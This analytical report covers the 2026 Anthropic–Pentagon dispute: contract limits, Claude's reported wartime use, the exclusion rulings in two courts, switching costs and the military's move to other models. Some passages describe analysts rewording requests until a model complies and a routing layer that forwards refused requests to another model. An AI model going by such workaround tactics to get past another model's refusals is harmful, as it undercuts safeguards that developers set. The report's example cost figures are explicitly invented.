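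OpenAI's agreement avoided the problem by tying its limits to existing law and policy. This allowed the Pentagon to say it had conceded nothing beyond them, while OpenAI could still say its principles were in the contract. Anthropic wanted limits that applied even where the law set none. The Pentagon and Anthropic may have come closer to agreement after 2 March, when the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's extra wording on purchased data. Two days later, Michael thought a deal with Anthropic was very close. The district court did not quote the last draft of that deal, so it is unclear which side had changed its position.

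### Claude in the Iran war

Claude was still on the Pentagon's classified networks when the war with Iran began on 28 February, because of the six-month phase-out. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered on 5 March to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from engineers, so that the military would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He wrote that Claude had helped American forces with intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, but did not say which of these it was doing in Iran.

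Press reports linked Claude to the selection of targets, which could mean many things. An officer using the Maven Smart System might ask Claude to summarise what is known about a building or to rank a list of sites by military importance. Ranking sites has much more influence on what the military attacks.

Early in the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American attack and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. In an interview with Bloomberg in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. If it had, he said, that use would not have violated the company's red lines.

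Amodei's remarks show how little the exclusion of autonomous weapons covers, though they are not evidence that Claude contributed. If an analyst relied on a mistaken summary from Claude and a commander then approved an attack on a school, Anthropic's policy would have permitted every step. Anthropic could not discover the mistake unless the Pentagon chose to share the details.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

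Government work was a small but fast-growing part of Anthropic's business. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had expected public-sector sales to reach an annual rate of "several hundred million dollars" in 2026 and billions within five years. Its total sales were running at about $14 billion a year in February. Anthropic could therefore survive the loss of every federal contract. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was far more dangerous, because many large companies do some business with the Pentagon.

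The effects began within days. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, and some customers ended their contracts. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Even before the ban, 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., had dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute.

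Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made these estimates while seeking urgent protection, so they probably lean towards the worst case. The court blocked the ban on 26 March, before the estimates could be tested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

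Anthropic's overall business kept growing rapidly. By early June its sales were running at about $47 billion a year, more than three times the February rate, according to Particle News. A new funding round valued the company at $965 billion (GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* (2026) gives the same figure). Demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so it could probably sell other customers much of the capacity that nervous contractors no longer wanted. A smaller company, or one that depended on defence work, could not have withstood the same treatment.

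The government remained a commercial risk to Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. This action was separate from the Pentagon dispute, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that investors now had to allow for a government willing to "switch off [the company's] flagship product overnight".

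As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its position on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026).

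## The government's legal powers over a supplier, and what the courts have ruled

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without accusing Anthropic of anything. American law gives officials several ways to deal with a supplier that will not accept their terms, from letting its contract run out to ordering it to deliver. Hegseth threatened to use the most severe of these, the Defense Production Act, but instead excluded Anthropic's products under two laws Congress passed to guard against spying and sabotage. A federal court in California has since struck down one exclusion, and a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

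### Ending a contract

The mildest step the government can take against a supplier is to let an agreement expire. A supplier has no right to a renewal, and the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. The Pentagon was therefore free to insist on an "any lawful use" clause and to buy elsewhere when Anthropic refused, and Anthropic never disputed this.

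Officials can also terminate a contract for the government's convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Under the standard commercial terms, the government pays for the work done and the reasonable cost of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Courts rarely interfere unless an official acted in bad faith.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to drop a supplier. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that it protects contractors from losing government work as punishment for speaking on public matters, though courts must weigh that right against the government's interests as a customer. The case concerned a rubbish collector in Kansas who had publicly criticised the county and then lost its business. In Anthropic's case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the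 government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would be unlawful, though Judge Rita Lin thought the law had already settled the question.

The Pentagon could not have removed Claude from its systems just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic, because the military used the model mostly through other companies. It would have had to negotiate a change to those companies' contracts or wait until it signed new ones. It therefore had good reason to want a stronger power.

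One such power is debarment. A debarred company can't win new contracts from any federal agency, usually for up to three years, and officials must give it notice and hear its response. Contractors may not give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. Lin cited this rule as a sign that the Pentagon had ordinary ways to deal with subcontractors. This is one of her weaker points, because officials debar companies for fraud, serious failure to perform a contract and similar misconduct, not for refusing to sign, and the exception for off-the-shelf products might well have covered the commercial version of Claude.

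### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president require a firm to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses it to get parts on time from suppliers that are willing to sell them. Wilfully refusing such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

An order to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms would have been fairly easy to defend, because the act covers services as well as goods and the Pentagon was already a customer. But Anthropic was willing to continue on those terms, so Hegseth needed the act only to remove the two exceptions.

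The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, because all its customers must accept one. The government could reply that the phrase refers to terms such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already written a looser policy for the military. The Commerce Department can also override this ground for rejection. No court has decided whether a usage policy counts as one of these terms, and the government would have had a reasonable chance of winning.

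An order to retrain Claude so that it refused less would have been much harder to defend. A company may reject an order for something it does not supply, and the act is for setting priorities and allocating what companies can produce, not redesigning their products. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators, but the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm and did not go to court. Anthropic probably would have gone to court, and it might also have argued that forcing a developer to train a model in values it rejects is compelled speech. Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

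The Pentagon might not have needed the model to be retrained. Claude Gov already refused fewer requests than the commercial model, so an order that only removed the two exceptions from the contract would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted.

If the Defense Production Act does not allow a particular order, the president cannot use a war to justify it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do so. No statute authorised the seizure, Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier, and the president's role as commander in chief did not give him that power. A president who wanted to force a company to retrain a model would therefore need a law authorising it. But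 *Youngstown* would not protect the company if a court read the Defense Production Act broadly enough to allow the order, or if Congress amended it to do so.

In California, Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to challenge a different order, Trump's instruction that every agency stop using its technology. Lin rejected that claim, holding that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority to give the order. The cases are quite different, since Truman took over private property while Trump told the government's own agencies what not to use.

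### The two exclusion laws

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a defence bill that Congress passed in 2010, when it feared that the global trade in computer equipment had left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is also available to civilian agencies. Both require a written finding that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

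| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
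| How far the ban reaches | Products for sensitive national-security systems, including those that contractors supply | The agency's own information technology contracts, and subcontracts on its work |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, within 60 days |

The 2010 law gives a supplier little protection before the decision, presumably because Congress had foreign agents and terrorists in mind. It relies instead on safeguards inside the government, requiring the defence secretary to consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not be enough.

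Under the 2018 law, an agency head can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections afterwards if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth used this procedure. According to Anthropic's brief, the company did not see the determination behind the notice until 19 March.

Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to do any business with a supplier, as Hegseth did in a post on X. The Pentagon also cannot use either law to decide what the Treasury or NASA may buy.

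Because only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under section 4713, Anthropic had to bring two cases.

### The California case

In California, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's post. On 26 March Lin blocked all three while the case continued. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and allowed it to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. The two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

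Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. The main free speech question was whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. The government's lawyers said it would, but Lin disagreed for three reasons.

Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and no official had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael's written reasons for the designation included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

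The long period without conflict is weaker evidence than Lin took it to be, because the Pentagon did not ask for "all lawful uses" until autumn 2025. Anthropic's public statement of 26 February was also its refusal, so it is hard to tell whether the publicity or the refusal provoked the response a day later. Michael's memorandum is much better evidence because it mentions the press, which the government had no need to do if only the contract term mattered.

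The government also asked Lin to apply the test from *Umbehr*, which gives officials more leeway when they act as a customer. She declined, because a customer can stop buying from a company but does not normally order thousands of other firms to stop dealing with it. She added that the government would lose under that test too.

Lin next found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials had publicly labelled the company a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so they should first have warned it and given it a chance to respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". That court held that the government should have given Hesai notice and shown it the unclassified evidence beforehand.

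A warning might have made a practical difference. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, Michael repeated the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic explained that it had no such access, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger from new versions. Since the Pentagon controls when it installs new versions, Lin saw no emergency to justify acting without notice.

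Lin also found several breaches of section 3252 itself. In her reading, the law targets covert acts such as hidden code, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any milder measure. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI, but Lin pointed out that nobody had changed the regulation.

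Finally, she concluded that security was a pretext. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She also cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and the government's talks in the spring about using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

Lin set the designation aside, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days. She also ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude on Trump's order. The Pentagon may still end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

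### The Washington case

Anthropic had less success in the D.C. Circuit. On 11 March it asked the court to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went ahead. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, in an unsigned order with no recorded dissent. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them.

The D.C. Circuit compared the harm to each side. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". They noted Amodei's public statement that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and evidence that the quarrel had made Claude more popular. They weighed this against the harm of forcing the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and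 told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

Katsas and Rao appeared to favour the government when the court heard the case on 19 May. Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026) and could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" (Law & Crime).

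Anthropic had meanwhile asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The decision, which the company received in early June, left the exclusion in place. The court combined a second petition from the company with the first, and on 25 September it rejected both by two votes to one.

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He described how Anthropic trains the model to follow broad principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way could decline a task that no contract mentions, so the Pentagon's concern about reliability is reasonable. It is less clear that the concern amounts to what the law calls a supply-chain risk.

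Anthropic argued that the law is about hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must mean harm before it counts as a risk. The majority disagreed. It read "manipulate" to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to decline a task manipulates the product to deny its use. The majority wrote that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling.

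The wording of section 4713 partly supports the majority's reading. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But the majority's reading covers many companies. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it controls the safety filters on its classified service, so OpenAI would meet the definition too. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary, but it makes that finding itself, and the majority thought courts owe the Pentagon more deference when it assesses national security.

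The majority held that the Pentagon met its procedural obligations by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair chance to object. That ruling depends on the matter having been urgent. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating after the determination, neither of which suggests an emergency. The government can reply that it had to stop adding Claude to new systems immediately, even if safely removing it from existing ones would take months.

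The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation. Lin had found retaliation for different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands.

Henderson's dissent was entirely about the definition of a supply-chain risk. She read section 4713 as a law against "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product.

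Henderson has the stronger argument. A general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. It would also be odd for Congress to use a supply-chain law to settle who decides the terms of a software licence. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements show what threats it had in mind. The strongest objection to Henderson's reading is that she has to interpret "any person" more narrowly than it sounds.

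### How both rulings can stand

Neither court has authority over the other, and they were reviewing different decisions. Lin could not rule on the section 4713 exclusion, because Congress had reserved review of it for the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit's approval of that exclusion did not revive the section 3252 designation, Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

The two rulings do not conflict on the statutes, because a company that is not an "adversary" under the 2010 law may still be "any person" under the 2018 one. They are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Hegseth invoked both laws on the same day, against the same company and for largely the same reasons, yet one court found that he was punishing criticism and the other that he was responding to a refused contract term. Lin had more to consider, including a presidential order that reached agencies with no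 military role, but she also held that the Pentagon's designation was itself retaliation. If the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take up the dispute.

For now the government has won on the issue that matters most to the Pentagon, because Section 4713 alone is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work on them. But civilian agencies may use Claude, and companies that supply the military may go on buying it for the rest of their business, which is the outcome that matters most for Anthropic's revenue.

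### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit, as well as with Lin's.

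The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to hear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are few, and appeals courts turn down most such petitions, but a divided ruling on a law that courts have rarely interpreted is a good candidate for review by the full court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

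Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon will remain in force until a court suspends or overturns it.

### What contractors have to do

MeriTalk reported after the April order that contractors must keep Anthropic out of their Pentagon work but may use Claude for other customers. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can use Claude to design a cabin for an airline but cannot hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on a bomber. The Pentagon's removal order also required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts, so a contractor has to read each contract for the exact wording. It must also check whether its subcontractors or the software it licenses depend on Claude.

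The hardest case is an engineer who uses an ordinary Claude subscription to help write software for a weapon. Anthropic is not a subcontractor on that project, and the finished software may contain no trace of the model. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation did not forbid such use, although the Pentagon could forbid it by other means, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Lin has since struck down that designation, and the government's statement may not apply to the section 4713 exclusion that survived. A careful contractor would ask the Pentagon's contracting officer for a written answer before letting the engineer use Claude.

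## What it takes to change supplier, and how to depend less on one

The Pentagon ordered Claude off its systems in March 2026 but went on using it for months, because it had no equally capable model ready on its classified networks. What a customer loses by changing supplier is its switching cost. A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

switching cost = migration cost + (months of transition × value lost per month)

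Migration cost is the money spent on licences, engineers, security testing and training. The value lost per month is the difference between what users could do with the old model and what they can do until the new one works properly.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a military headquarters that uses a language model every day for intelligence work.

| Invented figures | One supplier | Two suppliers, both models already installed |
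|---|---|---|
| Migration cost | $60 million | $20 million |
| Months of transition | 9 | 2 |
| Value lost per month | $30 million | $10 million |
| Switching cost | $330 million | $40 million |

When a defence department replaces its only AI supplier, analysts fall back on slower methods while the new model goes through security approval. Using two suppliers reduces this disruption because the second model already has its servers and approvals, some staff know how to use it, and less of the work has to move.

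If the supplier now demands an extra $100 million over the rest of the contract, the headquarters with one supplier should pay, because leaving would cost more than three times as much, but the headquarters with two should leave. A supplier can demand up to roughly the customer's switching cost if the rival's model is as good and costs the same. If the rival's model is worse, the supplier can demand more, because a customer that switched would still be worse off after the transition.

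A restriction on use works in much the same way, though it is harder to put a dollar figure on. If a ban rules out missions worth $200 million to the headquarters, the headquarters should accept the ban in the first case but not in the second. Hegseth evidently placed a very high value on contracts without such bans, since he went ahead with the change even though his own officials expected it to be massively disruptive.

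Keeping a second model ready costs money even when nobody needs it. If it costs $24 million a year and saves $290 million in a forced switch, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a switch is above about one in twelve. It may be worth having even if the chance is lower, because the first supplier will take it into account when setting a price.

Advance notice also lowers the switching cost. If the only supplier's model keeps running for six of the nine months, the headquarters loses value for only three, and the cost falls from $330 million to $150 million.

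### What the supplier stands to lose

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years and was capped at $200 million, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so the agreement would have supplied at most about 0.15% of it.

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms in February, the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of the company's annual sales, so the threat to cancel it was weak. The ban on commercial dealings was a much stronger threat.

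Palantir would find it harder to stop supplying the Pentagon, because governments provided more than half of its revenue in 2024. The Pentagon would struggle to run the Maven Smart System without Palantir, so both have a strong reason to settle a disagreement quietly.

### Taking Claude off the networks

Before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, people familiar with the dispute expected the military to need at least three months, and perhaps more than twelve, to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share it with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new model behaved as they expected.

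Only two large generative models were available on the classified networks, and only Claude was a frontier model. A defence official told Defense One that this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft. The Pentagon had divided its cloud contract among four companies to avoid depending on one, but its heavy use of Amazon still helped leave it with a single frontier model.

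The order of 6 March gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology, even from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical operations with "no viable alternative". An exempted unit could keep using Claude after the six months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

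Replacing the model itself was the easy part of the Pentagon's move away from Claude. A source close to Palantir called it simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained there that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software, in a few tightly controlled places, and could not set off a weapon.

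The software around the model was harder to change. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) for the Maven Smart System. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that the company would have to rebuild parts of the system. A prompt written for one model may not suit another. If Claude returned a table and its replacement returned a paragraph, the next program in the workflow might be unable to read it. Engineers have to find and fix such failures one at a time.

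In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). After an interview on 20 March, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had already decided not to use Claude in its part of Maven.

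Many users did not want to switch. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff were deliberately slow to do so, while others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, expecting a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

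On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If Stanley's estimate in March was right, Palantir probably needed no more than three or four months for the move.

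Other officials had put the total at close to 100% in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). They may have counted systems while Michael counted work, or they may have been too optimistic. By early October the Pentagon was saying it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

That statement is hard to reconcile with the use of Anthropic's Mythos by the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, about two months after the break. In August the agency still had permission to use versions of it on an "experimental" basis, to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. A former senior official told The New York Times (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that giving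 it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". It is unclear whether this use had ended by October or whether the Pentagon did not count it. The agency's access was also insecure, since parts of it lost Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The Air Force had trouble enforcing the ban among its suppliers as well. In mid-July it told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" instead. A Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" either way, because no part of its work depended on any one language model.

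### The companies that took Claude's place

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. The final release, War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reports from that day give different numbers. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counted six and mentioned Google separately, because news of Google's deal had come out earlier in the week. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the first press release listed seven and that Oracle joined a few hours later.

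The eight companies gave the Pentagon fewer than eight substitutes for Claude, because only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are known chiefly for leading closed models of their own. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing. Michael also mentioned open-source models as a new effort, and these probably come from Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up Nvidia backs. Some of the eight had signed contracts by 1 May, while others were still settling the details. The announcements included no prices or dates for when the models would be ready.

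Michael had wanted this range of suppliers since at least early March, when he said of the other developers, "I want all of them" (Fortune, 2026). By October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, listed them in a television interview and said that replacing Claude had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, so it has an interest in calling the change painless.

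### What the change cost

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published what the replacement cost, and nobody has published a test comparing Claude with another model on the same military work. The evidence comes from people who had to make the change and officials defending it.

In March one official told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large data sets, a job they had previously given to Claude. Developers were frustrated by the loss of Claude Code, which had been widely used for programming, and by the prospect of losing the agents they had built to sift data. An IT contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

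Michael gave a very different account in September. He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Both accounts may have been fair when they were given, since the rival models improved a good deal in those six months. But Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and was unlikely to admit that users missed its product.

Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The model itself probably accounts for little of that difference. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not be connected to other programs or to an email inbox and did not let them build agents, and Claude would have been much less useful under the same restrictions.

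Some of the harm from changing supplier may not show up in any budget. People who use a model for months learn which answers to distrust. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while the new model made different ones, and would trust the new model too much at first. In intelligence work, such an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

Most of the classified work moved in about six months, faster than the most pessimistic forecasts. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, had expected certification of a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and its leaders badly wanted the change to succeed. Officials also say they recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which suggests approval can be quick when they make it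 a priority. They were less successful with unclassified work. A defence official had expected more frontier models on GenAI.mil before the summer, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until the end of August.

Claude also kept running during the transition, and Anthropic had offered to help, so the military lost relatively little each month even though the work took half a year. The Pentagon might not have these advantages next time. If a supplier switched off its model overnight during a war, it would do much more harm, and the removal of Claude is only weak evidence about such a case.

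### Several suppliers

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. A second supplier protects the Pentagon against that risk, and against a developer that goes bankrupt, raises its price or insists on unwelcome terms.

The protection a second supplier offers depends on staff using its model regularly. If they have written and tested all their prompts for one model, a contract with another company saves them little of the work of switching. A headquarters could find out how ready it is to switch by working on its second model for a week every few months.

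Having several suppliers also helps little if they all refuse the same thing. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to join Anthropic in rejecting the two uses. If management had agreed, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, rely on xAI or use weaker models.

Being able to choose between models doesn't make it easier to leave the integrator either. The Pentagon ordered officials to make Maven a program of record in the same week that commanders were told to remove Claude. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) presented this as a consequence of the dispute. Sankar said that users building applications in Palantir's software choose the models, and that the ability to switch has driven the company's commercial growth. Palantir benefits if models become interchangeable, as long as Palantir remains hard to replace.

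### A routing layer that the government owns

The government could reduce that dependence by owning the software that connects its staff to the models. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design in which commercial models do the analysis while the state decides which model gets each task and what happens to the answer.

In their design, a request first passes through software that records where the data came from and how reliable it is. A routing layer then picks a model and puts its answer into a standard format, so that other programs can use it whichever company supplied the model. The system applies the military's own rules and sends ambiguous or serious cases to a person. It logs the model, version, prompt and any human intervention, and nothing the model produces can trigger an attack without authorised approval.

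If a model refuses to summarise a report on a chemical weapon, the routing layer could record the refusal and send the report to another company's model, or to a weaker one held in reserve. The analyst would get a summary, and the Pentagon would have a record to show the first supplier. Without such a system, analysts might reword the request until the model complied, or stop asking. Wei and Shu warn that organisations can gradually adapt their expectations to what their main supplier's model will do.

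One proposed test for buyers is whether a mission could continue if a single supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This test is useful for any system, including those without a routing layer.

The design is unproven. Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument with no experiments, and they withhold the internal mechanisms of the system behind it, so readers cannot judge how well the design would work or what it would cost. A routing layer can send a request to another model when one refuses, but it cannot remove the refusal from the first model's weights, and it does not help if every available model refuses. A standard format may also fail to support a new model's most useful features.

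Owning a routing layer would be the expensive part for the Pentagon. Palantir's AIP already connects Maven's users to language models. If the Pentagon bought a routing layer under an ordinary commercial licence, it would depend on the seller just as it now depends on Palantir. If it paid to have one developed, it would normally get unlimited rights in the code, but it would need engineers to maintain the code for years. A cheaper first step would be to own the prompts, workflows, logs and test questions, and to keep them in a format that another company's software could read.

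### Fixed versions and stored weights

The Pentagon can already decline an update on an isolated network and keep the version it has, but it may lack the legal right to use that version after the agreement ends. In the invented example, a right to run the old model for nine months after either side gave notice would cut the cost of leaving from $330 million to $60 million, which is the cost of migration.

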